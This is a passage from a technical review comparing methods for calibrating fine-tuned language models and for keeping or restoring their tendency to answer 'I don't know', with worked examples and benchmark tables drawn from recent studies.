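### Penalising every question

Wang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of penalising every training question, and also tried penalising as many questions as CogCalib does but choosing them at random. Accuracy fell in both cases.

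To find out why, they trained models on 1,000 known or 1,000 unknown questions from MedMCQA, with and without penalties. The penalties made little difference to accuracy on other subjects when the questions were known, but consistently lowered it when they were unknown. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learns most of what it needs for the new task from unknown questions, and that a penalty hinders this learning. When they chose the threshold for the highest overall sorting accuracy, the share of unknown questions penalised by mistake on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.9% to 4.8% and the tuned models became less accurate, which gives some support to their conclusion.

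The reason for the interference is less clear. Suppose a model assigns 10% probability to the right one of four options and 80% to a wrong one. Ordinary training pushes the right option's logit up by 0.90 and the wrong one's down by 0.80. Label smoothing reduces these figures to 0.825 and 0.775. This small weakening of the early gradients doesn't obviously explain a consistent loss of accuracy.

### Averaging over many adapters

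Ordinary LoRA produces one adapter, a pair of matrices $A$ and $B$. When the dataset is small, other adapters may fit the training answers equally well but disagree on new questions. Suppose three such adapters give "yes" probabilities of 98%, 95% and 20% on the same question. Their average, 71%, takes account of the disagreement, while a developer who had trained only the first would see 98%.

Bayesian versions of LoRA learn a probability distribution over the adapter's weights, draw several adapters from it and average their predictions. The Laplace approximation builds this distribution from an ordinary trained adapter by measuring how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Where the loss rises slowly, the training data constrains the weights only loosely, so the distribution is wide. BLoB instead learns the distribution during training, but treats the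 adapter's weights as independent of one another.

Lin and colleagues' version, Bayesian-LoRA, learns a distribution over a small matrix $U$, 9 by 9 in their main tests, for each of $A$ and $B$. Two learned matrices expand a sample of $U$ to the full size of $A$ or $B$, and the method then adds a little random noise. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\text{training answers} \mid A, B)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

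The first term rewards adapters that fit the training answers. The second penalizes the learned distribution $q$ more the further it moves from a broad starting distribution $p_0$ centred on zero, which discourages $q$ from shrinking to a single adapter. When Lin and colleagues forced $q$ to shrink almost to a point, the results on OpenBookQA matched those of ordinary LoRA, with an ECE of 9.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the full version.

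They tuned Llama-2-7B on six multiple-choice or yes-or-no tasks. The accuracy and ECE below are averages over the six tasks, and the times are multiples of the ordinary LoRA times.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Training time | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 75.9% | 18.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout sampling | 75.6% | 17.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 6.4 | not given | not given |
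| Laplace approximation | 76.1% | 4.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 5.1 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 78.0% | 5.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The three Bayesian methods were about equally well calibrated. Bayesian-LoRA's advantages are its speed and slightly higher accuracy. The table gives BLoB's time for four samples but its accuracy and ECE for ten, so BLoB would need more time than listed to get those results. Temperature scaling, which takes very little extra computing, achieved about 90% of Bayesian-LoRA's reduction in ECE. C-LoRA, a newer method, had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on four of the six tasks but was less accurate on all six.

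The extra overhead is easier to justify on unfamiliar subjects. After tuning on OpenBookQA, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 16.5 points on law, against 35.2 for ordinary LoRA, 22.7 for temperature scaling and 23.9 for the Laplace approximation. On health, Bayesian-LoRA had 12.9 points, ordinary LoRA 34.2, temperature scaling 17.4 and the Laplace approximation 17.6. On engineering, the Laplace approximation did better than Bayesian-LoRA, with 12.8 points against 20.4. None of these results is good enough to rely on. Bayesian-LoRA answered only 38% of the law questions correctly, and its ECE of 16.5 points suggests that its average confidence was about 54%.

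Some of the gain may come from label smoothing, which Lin and colleagues also used ($\epsilon = 0.1$) to train Bayesian-LoRA. They state that all methods shared the same settings, but on the small WinoGrande set, ordinary LoRA's accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of nearly 99%, which would be surprising for a model trained with that much smoothing. The OpenBookQA test with a shrunken distribution is better evidence that the averaging itself helps, assuming that both versions used smoothing.

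The small WinoGrande set also shows why ECE alone is not enough. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE there, at 4.9 points, but its average loss was 0.79, higher than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving both options 50% every time. Bayesian-LoRA must therefore have made some mistakes with extremely high confidence. Temperature scaling had a higher ECE, at 12.8 points, but a lower loss of 0.68.

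Training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay on the medium WinoGrande set, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.3%, but ECE worsened from 3.0 to 7.9 points. That change is larger than the differences in average ECE among the three Bayesian methods.

Lin and colleagues also tested larger models on maths problems. Bayesian-LoRA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 12.2 to 5.8 points, and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, from 9.0 to 6.3. One small trial, on a 30-problem maths competition, also measured the untuned model. The ECE of Qwen3-14B was 9.1 points before tuning, 11.3 after ordinary LoRA and 5.3 after Bayesian-LoRA. With so few problems, this is only weak evidence that a remedy can leave a model better calibrated than before tuning.

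### Training on the original task as well

He and colleagues tried an older remedy in 2023. To counter forgetting, they kept training RoBERTa to predict hidden words while it learned the new task:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{hidden words}}.$$

In one version, the hidden words came from the new task's text. In another, they came from encyclopedia text in RoBERTa's pre-training data, and the targets were the original model's probabilities for each hidden word. Matching these probabilities keeps the tuned model's predictions close to the original's while allowing its weights to change.

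The encyclopedia version did best where the test text differed most from the training text. After training on pairs of questions from one website, RoBERTa had an ECE of 10.1 points on pairs of sentences from Twitter. Training it to also predict hidden words in the task's own text lowered this to 6.5 points, and using encyclopedia text instead lowered it to 1.3, with slightly higher accuracy. LoRA alone lowered the ECE only to 8.6, and a penalty on moving the weights away from their original values lowered it to 8.0.

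Adding label smoothing to the encyclopedia version reduced ECE from 5.2 points to 1.6 on a commonsense test. On the Twitter pairs, where little overconfidence remained, it raised ECE from 1.3 to 2.2.

The theory of next-token training gives reason to expect a similar result in newer models, because continued training on general text also penalises confident mistakes outside the new domain. But He and colleagues tested only RoBERTa, not a chat model. Their best version also needs text from the original pre-training data, which many developers don't release. *BaseCal* (2026) builds on the same idea but uses signals from the base model to calibrate the later one, which requires neither retraining on old text nor labelled answers.

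### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs its own remedies because it usually rewards right answers without penalising confidence in wrong ones. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but left models overconfident and less well calibrated. The paper also tested a form of reinforcement learning modified to take calibration into account, which removed the extreme overconfidence while maintaining accuracy.

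Training that rewards accurate stated confidence can reward only the values a model produces. If a model states "95%" in 99 replies out of 100 and "60%" in one, it has very few chances to learn when "60%" is appropriate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that existing reasoning models mostly state a few high values, and that this persisted throughout reinforcement learning. Their method, CalibSFT, uses supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wider range of values. Across 16 maths and general reasoning benchmarks, it reduced calibration error with five reinforcement learning methods and kept accuracy about the same.

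### Effects on "I don't know"

Wang and colleagues, who tested CogCalib, and Lin and colleagues, who tested Bayesian-LoRA, did not measure whether the tuned models still abstain, and most of their tests could not have shown this. In the multiple-choice tests, Lin and colleagues computed probabilities only for the listed options, so the model could not decline to answer.

Label smoothing seems unlikely to protect abstention. It gives the opening tokens of "I'm not aware" a target probability of less than one in a million with Llama 3's vocabulary. CogCalib may do even less, because it keeps the ordinary loss for unknown questions until the model has learned them, and ordinary training should weaken abstention most on those questions.

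Bayesian-LoRA has a slightly better chance of preserving some of the starting model's behaviour, because it penalises moving away from a starting distribution centred on an adapter that changes nothing. A strong enough signal from the training data would still override this penalty.

Training a chat model on general text could make it abstain less, because the training makes it behave more like a base model, which rarely abstains. A developer who wants to preserve abstention would probably need to include examples of it in the training data, or train the model to match the original chat model's replies instead of ordinary text.

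## Trials of recalibration after fine-tuning

A hospital that buys a medical model cannot change how the developer trained it, but it can correct the model's confidence. Recalibration replaces the tuned model's confidence score with one closer to the model's actual accuracy. The simplest methods fit one or two parameters using questions with known answers. Others use the base model's confidence, or train the tuned model further to make its stated confidence more accurate.

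### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a $T$ below 1 concentrates it. To choose $T$, a developer runs the model on labelled questions that it has not trained on and keeps the value that gives the lowest average loss.

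| Option | Logit | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 83% | 58% |
| B | 2 | 11% | 21% |
| C | 1 | 4% | 13% |
| D | 0 | 2% | 8% |

If the model is right on 58% of questions like this one, $T = 2$ is the right correction. The model's answer is A at both temperatures, because dividing the logits by a positive number does not change their order. If the correct answer is B, the model is still wrong at $T = 2$, but with lower confidence.

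Temperature scaling can change which questions the model is most confident about when there are more than two options. Suppose question X has logits 3.2, 0, 0 and 0, while question Y has 2, 0, −10 and −10. At $T = 1$ the model is 89% confident on X and 88% on Y. At $T = 2$ it is 62% confident on X and 73% on Y, because X has three plausible alternatives that gain probability and Y has only one. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly raise or lower the AUROC, but it is not designed to improve it.

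### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling needs the model's logits, which some commercial models don't expose, and it does nothing for stated confidence. Platt scaling works on any confidence score $c$:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + b)}}.$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ so that $c'$ predicts as well as possible which labelled answers were right. For example, with $a = 4$ and $b = -3$, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 69%, and 70% becomes 45%.

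As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. If the original confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the best $a$ is close to zero, and every answer gets a corrected confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled answers by confidence and finds the step function that best fits the results without ever decreasing. If a model is right on 5 of 10 answers at 70% confidence, 7 of 10 at 80%, and 6 of 10 at 90%, the method merges the last two groups because accuracy drops between them. It then maps 70% to 50%, and both 80% and 90% to 65%. Because it has no fixed formula, isotonic regression can follow patterns that Platt's smooth curve would miss, but each step depends only on the answers near it, so it usually needs more labelled data. The merged groups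 create ties, which can change the AUROC slightly. Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't change any of the model's answers.

### A trial on medical images

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested these corrections on eight general-purpose models that accept images. They pooled three public question sets, mostly about radiology images, which together had 670 yes-or-no questions and 1,342 open ones. All eight were overconfident, including the largest model, which had 38 billion parameters.

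The table shows the ECE (in points) of stated confidence, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fitted each correction on one part of the data and tested it on another.

| Correction | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 41.9 |
| Platt scaling | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Changing the prompt did much less. The researchers tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, for confidence in a separate question, and for words such as "highly likely" instead of numbers. They also tried warning the model that it would be punished for confident mistakes. Only asking for three guesses with a probability for each helped consistently, and this still left an ECE of 35.6 points on open questions.

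Byun and colleagues put more weight on adaptive calibration error, which uses bins with equal numbers of answers. Platt scaling reduced this error only to 10.9 points on yes-or-no questions and 10.0 on open ones. Much of the remaining error may be noise. If each test portion held a fifth of the questions and was split into ten bins, a bin would contain about 13 yes-or-no questions or 27 open ones. Chance alone would then give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 10 points on the yes-or-no questions and 8 on the open ones. ECE, by contrast, may understate the error because the corrected scores bunch in a few wide bins.

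Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct, both before and after the correction. On yes-or-no questions, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60 for the three models. For the model at 0.52, Platt scaling can do little more than set the confidence of every answer close to the model's average accuracy.

To improve the ranking, the researchers added a second measurement, $h$, which estimates whether the model is making up its answer instead of reading the image. They sampled ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, and computed $h$ from how the answers varied. Their extended version of Platt scaling is

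$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + bh + d)}}.$$

Two answers with the same stated confidence can now get different corrected scores. The AUROC rose by 5.3 percentage points on average across all eight models, with larger gains on open questions. Just 10 to 25 labeled examples gave most of the benefit, and more than about 200 added little. The main drawback is that the correction requires 20 extra answers for each question.

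None of these models had undergone medical fine-tuning, so the trial doesn't show how well the corrections would work on a fine-tuned model. But the formulas don't depend on why a model is overconfident, and temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE in Lin and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned models.

### When the questions change

A fitted correction works on new questions only if a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy as it did on the labelled questions used for fitting. This did not hold for the model that Wang and colleagues tuned on science questions, which was just as confident on psychology but much less accurate. Even a perfect correction for science would leave it overconfident by about 11 points on psychology.

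A correction fitted on one set of questions can also do harm on another. The best temperature for hard questions may be very high, which would make the same model underconfident on easy ones. *BaseCal* measured this by fitting temperature scaling for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on one of four sets of factual questions and testing it on the others. ECE was on average 8.9 points higher than when the fitting and test questions came from the same set. Across the three models tested, the largest increase was 21.6 points.

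In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed few-shot recalibration, which fits a separate correction for each subject without labelled answers from that subject. They trained a second language model, LLaMA-7B, to read 20 unlabelled questions and predict the main model's accuracy on similar ones. The training data came from 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled questions from different subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history.

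The second model predicts a precision curve, which gives the share of right answers among all those above a given confidence. Subtraction turns this curve into corrected confidences. Suppose the curve predicts that 80% of the 100 answers with confidence above 0.8 are right, and 90% of the 60 answers above 0.9. The 40 answers between 0.8 and 0.9 must then include 80 − 54 = 26 right ones, so their corrected confidence is 65%. The training penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates, because trusting a wrong answer usually does more harm than checking a right one.

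The table gives average ECE, in points, on new mixtures. XNLI is a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages. For each pair, the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Correction | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM2-Large, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 6.3 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| Temperature fitted to 20 labelled questions | 7.9 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
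| Few-shot recalibration | 5.3 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| True curve for each mixture | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Using one temperature for all subjects barely helped, and fitting one to only 20 labelled questions gave worse calibration than no correction. Few-shot recalibration did best among the practical methods, but the last row shows that it removed only a small part of the error.

The predicted curve was more useful for choosing which answers to trust. When Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of PaLM2-Large's accepted answers on MMLU to be right, it gave a high enough threshold for 85% of the mixtures, while a single curve for all subjects did so for 64%. However, the system accepted fewer of the model's right answers with the predicted curve, 80% instead of 88%.

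The MMLU mixtures contained the same 57 subjects as the training data. On XNLI, the researchers also held out ten combinations of language and text type. The method reached the 90% target for 74% of those mixtures, compared with 63% for the single curve. They did not test free-text answers or models fine-tuned for a specific domain.

### Using the base model as a reference

Base models are often better calibrated than the chat models made from them, and *BaseCal* uses this to correct the chat model's confidence without any labelled answers. In its simpler version, the chat model writes a reply and the base model reads the question and that reply. The corrected confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the reply's $n$ tokens:

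$$c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This requires running two models. A version that needs less compute trains a single matrix and offset to convert the chat model's final-layer activations into those the base model would have for the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the converted activations into probabilities. The training uses up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, without their answers, and leaves both models' weights unchanged. In both versions, users see the chat model's original reply.

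On TriviaQA, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 17.3 points using its own token probabilities and 3.1 using the base model's probabilities for the same replies. The figures were 34.1 and 11.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 21.2 and 2.7 for Olmo2-7B. The next table gives the average ECE of these three models, in points, on each of five datasets. Only the method in the last column used labelled answers.

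| Test set | Chat model's own probabilities | Base model reads the reply | Converted activations | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 24.2 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Natural Questions | 48.3 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| WebQuestions | 39.9 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 7.8 |
| SQuAD | 52.4 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 20.4 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 |
| Average | 37.0 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 8.7 |

Using the base model roughly halved the calibration error, but temperature scaling did better on the four free-text sets when it had labels from the same set. Temperature scaling did poorly on MMLU, probably because the temperature was badly fitted. For Qwen2.5-7B, the temperature fitted on labels left an ECE of 22.6 points, while DACA, an earlier method that also uses a single temperature but sets it by matching the base model's probabilities, reached 7.0.

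An ECE of over 26 points on Natural Questions and SQuAD is still very high. Part of the error may come from averaging token probabilities. If a model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.50 and then "Armstrong" 0.99, the average is about 0.75, although the probability of the full name is only about 0.50. The later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first, whether or not the name is right.

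Using the base model makes recalibration more reliable when the questions change. For Llama-3.1-8B, the version with converted activations had almost the same ECE on average when its training questions came from a different dataset. It also worked on Olmo2 after each stage of post-training, reducing ECE on TriviaQA from 16.3 points to 5.8 after supervised fine-tuning, from 19.6 to 2.7 after direct preference optimisation, and from 21.2 to 3.1 after reinforcement learning.

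*BaseCal* tested only general models, not domain fine-tuned ones, for which the base model may be a worse guide. If a company tunes a model to recall its contracts, for example, the base model has never seen them, so it would give a low probability to a correct delivery address and perhaps an equally low one to an invented address. The correction would then make the tuned model underconfident instead of overconfident about everything it had learned from tuning. The correction should work better on medical or legal questions that the base model already knows something about.

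### Training a model to state its confidence

Another option is to train the tuned model again to state its confidence accurately. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled ten answers to each training question and measured the share that agreed with the most common answer. They checked how often the model was right at each level of agreement and used that rate as the target confidence. For example, if the model was right on 60% of the questions where nine of the ten answers agreed, the target for those questions was 60%. They added a little noise to these targets and trained the model to give its most common answer followed by the target.

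Training GPT-4.1-mini on a subject lowered its ECE on new questions from the same subject by 0.57, pooled over three datasets, and hardly changed its accuracy. The following table shows results for a copy trained on all three datasets together. The last column adds a second exercise, in which the model picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

| Test set | In the training data | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE after both exercises |
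|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | Yes | 61 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.67 | – |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Yes | 75 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.77 | – |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 42 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.86 | – |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 23 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 15 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 33 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 15 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | No | 10 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 13 |

This training improved the AUROC on all six sets, which Platt scaling cannot do. But ECE on new subjects improved much less, by only 3 points when pooled, because calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. The model may have learned partly to lower its confidence in general, which helps only where its confidence was too high.

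The starting figures make the gains look larger than they might be in practice. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 75 points on school maths only if its accuracy is at most 25%. GPT-4.1-mini should do far better than that when it can write out its working, so it presumably had to answer immediately.

The result depended on the labels. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw level of agreement without converting it to accuracy, ECE on the three trained subjects was between 23 and 37 points. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, so training on agreement alone made it overconfident. This suggests doing a domain model's confidence training last, because targets set before domain fine-tuning would describe a model with different answers and accuracy.

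In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained the stated confidence of MedGemma-4B-IT, an already specialised model. They took 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images and made four versions of each by either keeping the image or replacing it with a black square, and either keeping the wrong options or swapping them for others. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target confidence $p$ for that version. One part of the training made confidence fall by as much as accuracy did when the image was removed. Another kept the model's answers close to those of the original model.

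| Test set | Accuracy before and after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before and after | ECE of a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (trained on) | 70.5%, 80.5% | 14.6 | 18.4 | 0.63, 0.93 | 20.5 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5%, 46.3% | 44.5 | 9.7 | 0.53, 0.64 | 4.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8%, 23.4% | 65.6 | 18.4 | 0.49, 0.51 | 26.2 |
| Average | 46.6%, 50.1% | 41.6 | 15.5 | 0.55, 0.69 | 17.1 |

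The last column, calculated from the starting model's accuracy, shows what its ECE would be if it gave every answer 50% confidence. The average would be 17.1 points, nearly as good as the trained model's 15.5. Most of the reduction in ECE is therefore possible without learning anything about individual questions.

The method also pulls confidence towards 50%, to stop the model from settling on extreme values. For a confidence $c$, the two main parts of the loss amount to

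$$\lambda\,(c - p)^2 + (1 - \lambda)\,(c - 0.5)^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = \lambda p + (1 - \lambda) \times 0.5$. With the setting used for MedGemma, $\lambda = 0.2$, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time would have an ideal confidence of only 56% if nothing else affected it. The part of the loss that compares the four versions counteracts some of this compression. The pull towards 50% probably explains why ECE rose on the dataset used for training, where the model was right about 80% of the time.

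The AUROC of 0.93 on the trained dataset is the better evidence, since it means stated confidence became very good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Little of this improvement carried over to PMC-VQA, and on the difficult MedXpertQA questions stated confidence was still no better than chance at separating them. The extra training can also make the model less accurate. When Senoglu and colleagues removed the part of the training that preserved the model's original answers, accuracy fell by 15 points on PMC-VQA and 11 on MedXpertQA.

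Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, trained models on other high-stakes fields, cybersecurity and finance, with the narrower goal of making the models' most confident answers especially accurate. Their method, HyTuning, combines supervised training on 100 worked solutions with reinforcement learning on 3,000 unlabelled questions. It rewards the model for being certain, but gives this reward less weight when the model does not become steadily more certain of its answer as it reasons.

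On a 500-question cybersecurity exam, the tuned Qwen2.5-3B was right on 73% of all questions and on 21 (84%) of the 25 answers it was most confident about, though 25 answers are too few to be sure of the size of the difference. Ma and colleagues measured how well confidence ranks answers but did not report ECE or stated confidence, so their results don't show that HyTuning recalibrates a model. For their finance tests, they reported only accuracy.

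### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in what a developer needs in order to use them.

| Method | Labelled answers needed | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Different kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Some from the domain | Logits | Almost none | ECE 8.9 points higher on average in one test |
| Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Some from the domain | Any confidence score | Almost none | Same assumption as temperature scaling |
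| Platt scaling with a hallucination score, Byun and colleagues | About 100 to 200 | Replies and a confidence score | 20 more replies | Little change between three sets of medical images |
| Few-shot recalibration, Li and colleagues | Many, from many subjects | Token probabilities | One run of a 7B model per group of questions | Some benefit on unseen text types |
| Base model reads the reply, *BaseCal* | None | Base model's probabilities | One pass through the base model | Nothing to refit, but large errors on hard sets |
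| Converted activations, *BaseCal* | None | Weights of both models | Almost none | ECE almost unchanged on average |
| Confidence training, Steyvers and colleagues | Many, from several subjects | Ability to fine-tune | A few more tokens | ECE 3 points lower, but worse on one of three sets |
| Confidence training, Senoglu and colleagues | 4,000 | Weights | A few more tokens | Much lower ECE, weak ranking |

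A hospital with a few hundred checked answers from its own use of a model should probably start with Platt scaling, which takes little computation and works even when the model gives only a stated confidence. When doctors later begin to ask about a new specialty, the corrected scores may be wrong but look as plausible as before, and only checked answers from that specialty can reveal the error. Those answers would also be enough to refit the correction, so regular checking improves calibration more than fitting a more elaborate formula once.

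## Trials of methods that keep or restore "I don't know"

Recalibration does not change a model's replies, so it cannot make the model decline instead of inventing an answer. Developers can try to do that by changing the training data or procedure, or by repairing the weights after training.

### Relabelling questions the model can't answer

Ordinary domain data never contains "I don't know", so the simplest remedy is to add it. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which PaLM 2-S knew half of the answers, and replaced the answers it didn't know with "I don't know". The table shows the results per 100 test questions, calculated from the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those.

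| Label on unknown training questions | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | Stopped at the peak | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0% |
| The real answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped at the peak | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 61.8% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 | 61.8% |

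With early stopping, relabelling reduced the model's right answers by about 7 per 100 questions and its wrong answers by about 35. Declining questions at random would have left the model right on 43% of those it answered, so the relabelled model was clearly selective about which questions it declined. If relabelling changed only which questions the model answered, the ordinary version was right on about 16% of the questions that the relabelled version declined.

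With relabelling, accuracy on answered questions also stayed at 61.8% after 50 training passes, whereas it fell by 4 points without relabelling. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy falls because models memorise unfamiliar facts, since relabelling left none to memorise.

PaLM 2-S is a base model, and it answered every question when its training data contained no abstentions. The experiment therefore shows that relabelling can create abstention, which is slightly different from preserving a chat model's existing tendency to abstain. Sorting the questions also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated 170 answers to each one, more than 15 million in total, and a developer with a different starting model would have to sort them again.

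The bigger drawback is that a model trained on relabelled data doesn't learn the new facts. A hospital could still use relabelling to teach a model the style and format of good medical answers, but it wouldn't suit a company that wants a model to recite its contracts, because the model would learn to answer "I don't know" when asked about them.

### R-Tuning in two trials

R-Tuning is an older method based on the same idea. As Shen and colleagues describe it, R-Tuning separates questions the model can answer from those it can't, and adds an expression of uncertainty after the answers to those it can't. In their trials with contracts, authors and news, the R-Tuned models declined between 0% and 19% of questions about fictitious things, hardly different from LoRA alone. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced, the R-Tuned Llama replied "Abraham Accords" and expressed no doubt.

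Shi and colleagues had more success with refusal-aware instruction tuning (RAIT). This recovery training made their tuned model decline more FalseQA questions of every kind, and the other test sets show the same pattern. After HotpotQA tuning, a second round of training on 5,000 examples raised the implied abstention rate from about 37% to 91% on unanswerable questions and from 11% to 62% on answerable ones. The average refusal gap rose only from 31 to 33 points, and after MedMCQA tuning it shrank from 35 points to 24.

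The order of training probably explains much of the difference between the two trials. Shi and colleagues taught abstention last, so no later training could remove it. Shen and colleagues' models had to learn to abstain while also memorising facts that were all unknown to them by design, and those two goals conflict.

The form of the examples may also matter. A training reply that gives the answer first and the doubt second still teaches the model to open with a name or a number. The human judges in Shen and colleagues' trial rejected partial guesses and vague hedging, so they might also have rejected a reply that gave an answer and then doubted it. Neither group varied these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

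### Mixing examples of abstention into the data

Another option is to leave the domain data unchanged and add separate examples of abstention. Shi and colleagues, who call this rehearsal, mixed a small portion of such examples into the domain data. After HotpotQA tuning, this produced the model that refused nearly every FalseQA question despite an F1 of 67%. It was almost as indiscriminate elsewhere. Its implied abstention rates, averaged over the four evenly split test sets, are 98% on unanswerable questions and 93% on answerable ones.

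Even so, this model got 29.2% of HotpotQA's own test questions right, only 1.5 points less than without rehearsal, so it can't have been refusing nearly all of them. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to recognise the dataset. If every HotpotQA question in training has an answer and the abstentions all come from other sources, the model can do well in training by answering anything that looks like HotpotQA and declining the rest, whether or not it has the information to answer correctly.

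This would also explain why relabelling worked better for Gekhman and colleagues. Their relabelled questions had the same form as the ones they left alone, such as "Where is Benedict located?" and "Where is Paris located?", so the model couldn't use the phrasing to tell them apart. It could reduce its training loss only by learning something about which places it knew, or by memorising individual questions.

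Shen and colleagues tried a heavier mixture, which they call experience replay. They added one example of abstention for every domain example, using real and invented questions that the starting model had never seen. The tuned models abstained on 49% to 81% of the questions about fictitious things, far more than with R-Tuning. Shen and colleagues did not report how often these models declined ordinary questions, so some of this abstention may have been as indiscriminate as it was with rehearsal.

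### How SEAT works

Shen and colleagues' own method, SEAT (sparse entity-aware tuning), has three parts. It generates its comparison examples from the domain data and needs no written examples of abstention.

1. The program picks 20% of the model's weights at random and trains only those. The other 80% stay at their starting values.
2. For each training example, it makes one altered copy in which an invented name replaces the subject. A question about the delivery address in one company's contract becomes the same question about a company the model has never encountered.
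3. The model learns the original examples in the usual way. On the altered copies, a penalty discourages its predictions from departing from those of the starting model.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an altered example and $\gamma$ is 1 throughout. The KL divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Suppose the starting model gives a 95% probability to abstaining on an altered question and 5% to answering. If the tuned model is split evenly between the two, the penalty is 0.49. If it has reversed the original probabilities, the penalty is 2.65.

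The starting model normally declines questions about invented companies, so the penalty teaches the tuned model to keep declining them. Ordinary domain data lacks this training to decline. An altered question differs from the original only in its subject, so the model can't satisfy both parts of the loss by recognising a style of question and has to learn which names it has facts about.

### SEAT's results

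The table gives the percentage of the 187 questions about fictitious things on which human judges accepted the reply as an abstention.

| Method | Llama, contracts | Llama, authors | Llama, news | Qwen, contracts | Qwen, authors | Qwen, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Experience replay | 81 | 49 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 78 |
| SEAT | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

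SEAT did this without impairing the training. Its models reproduced the reference answers almost perfectly, with ROUGE-1 scores of at least 0.987. Two older methods for protecting earlier skills were much worse at preserving abstention. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and CLoRA, which restricts the direction of LoRA's updates, did so on at most 27% of the questions.

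Shen and colleagues report a relative improvement of 18% to 101% over experience replay, the strongest competing method. The abstention rates themselves differ by 15 to 49 percentage points.

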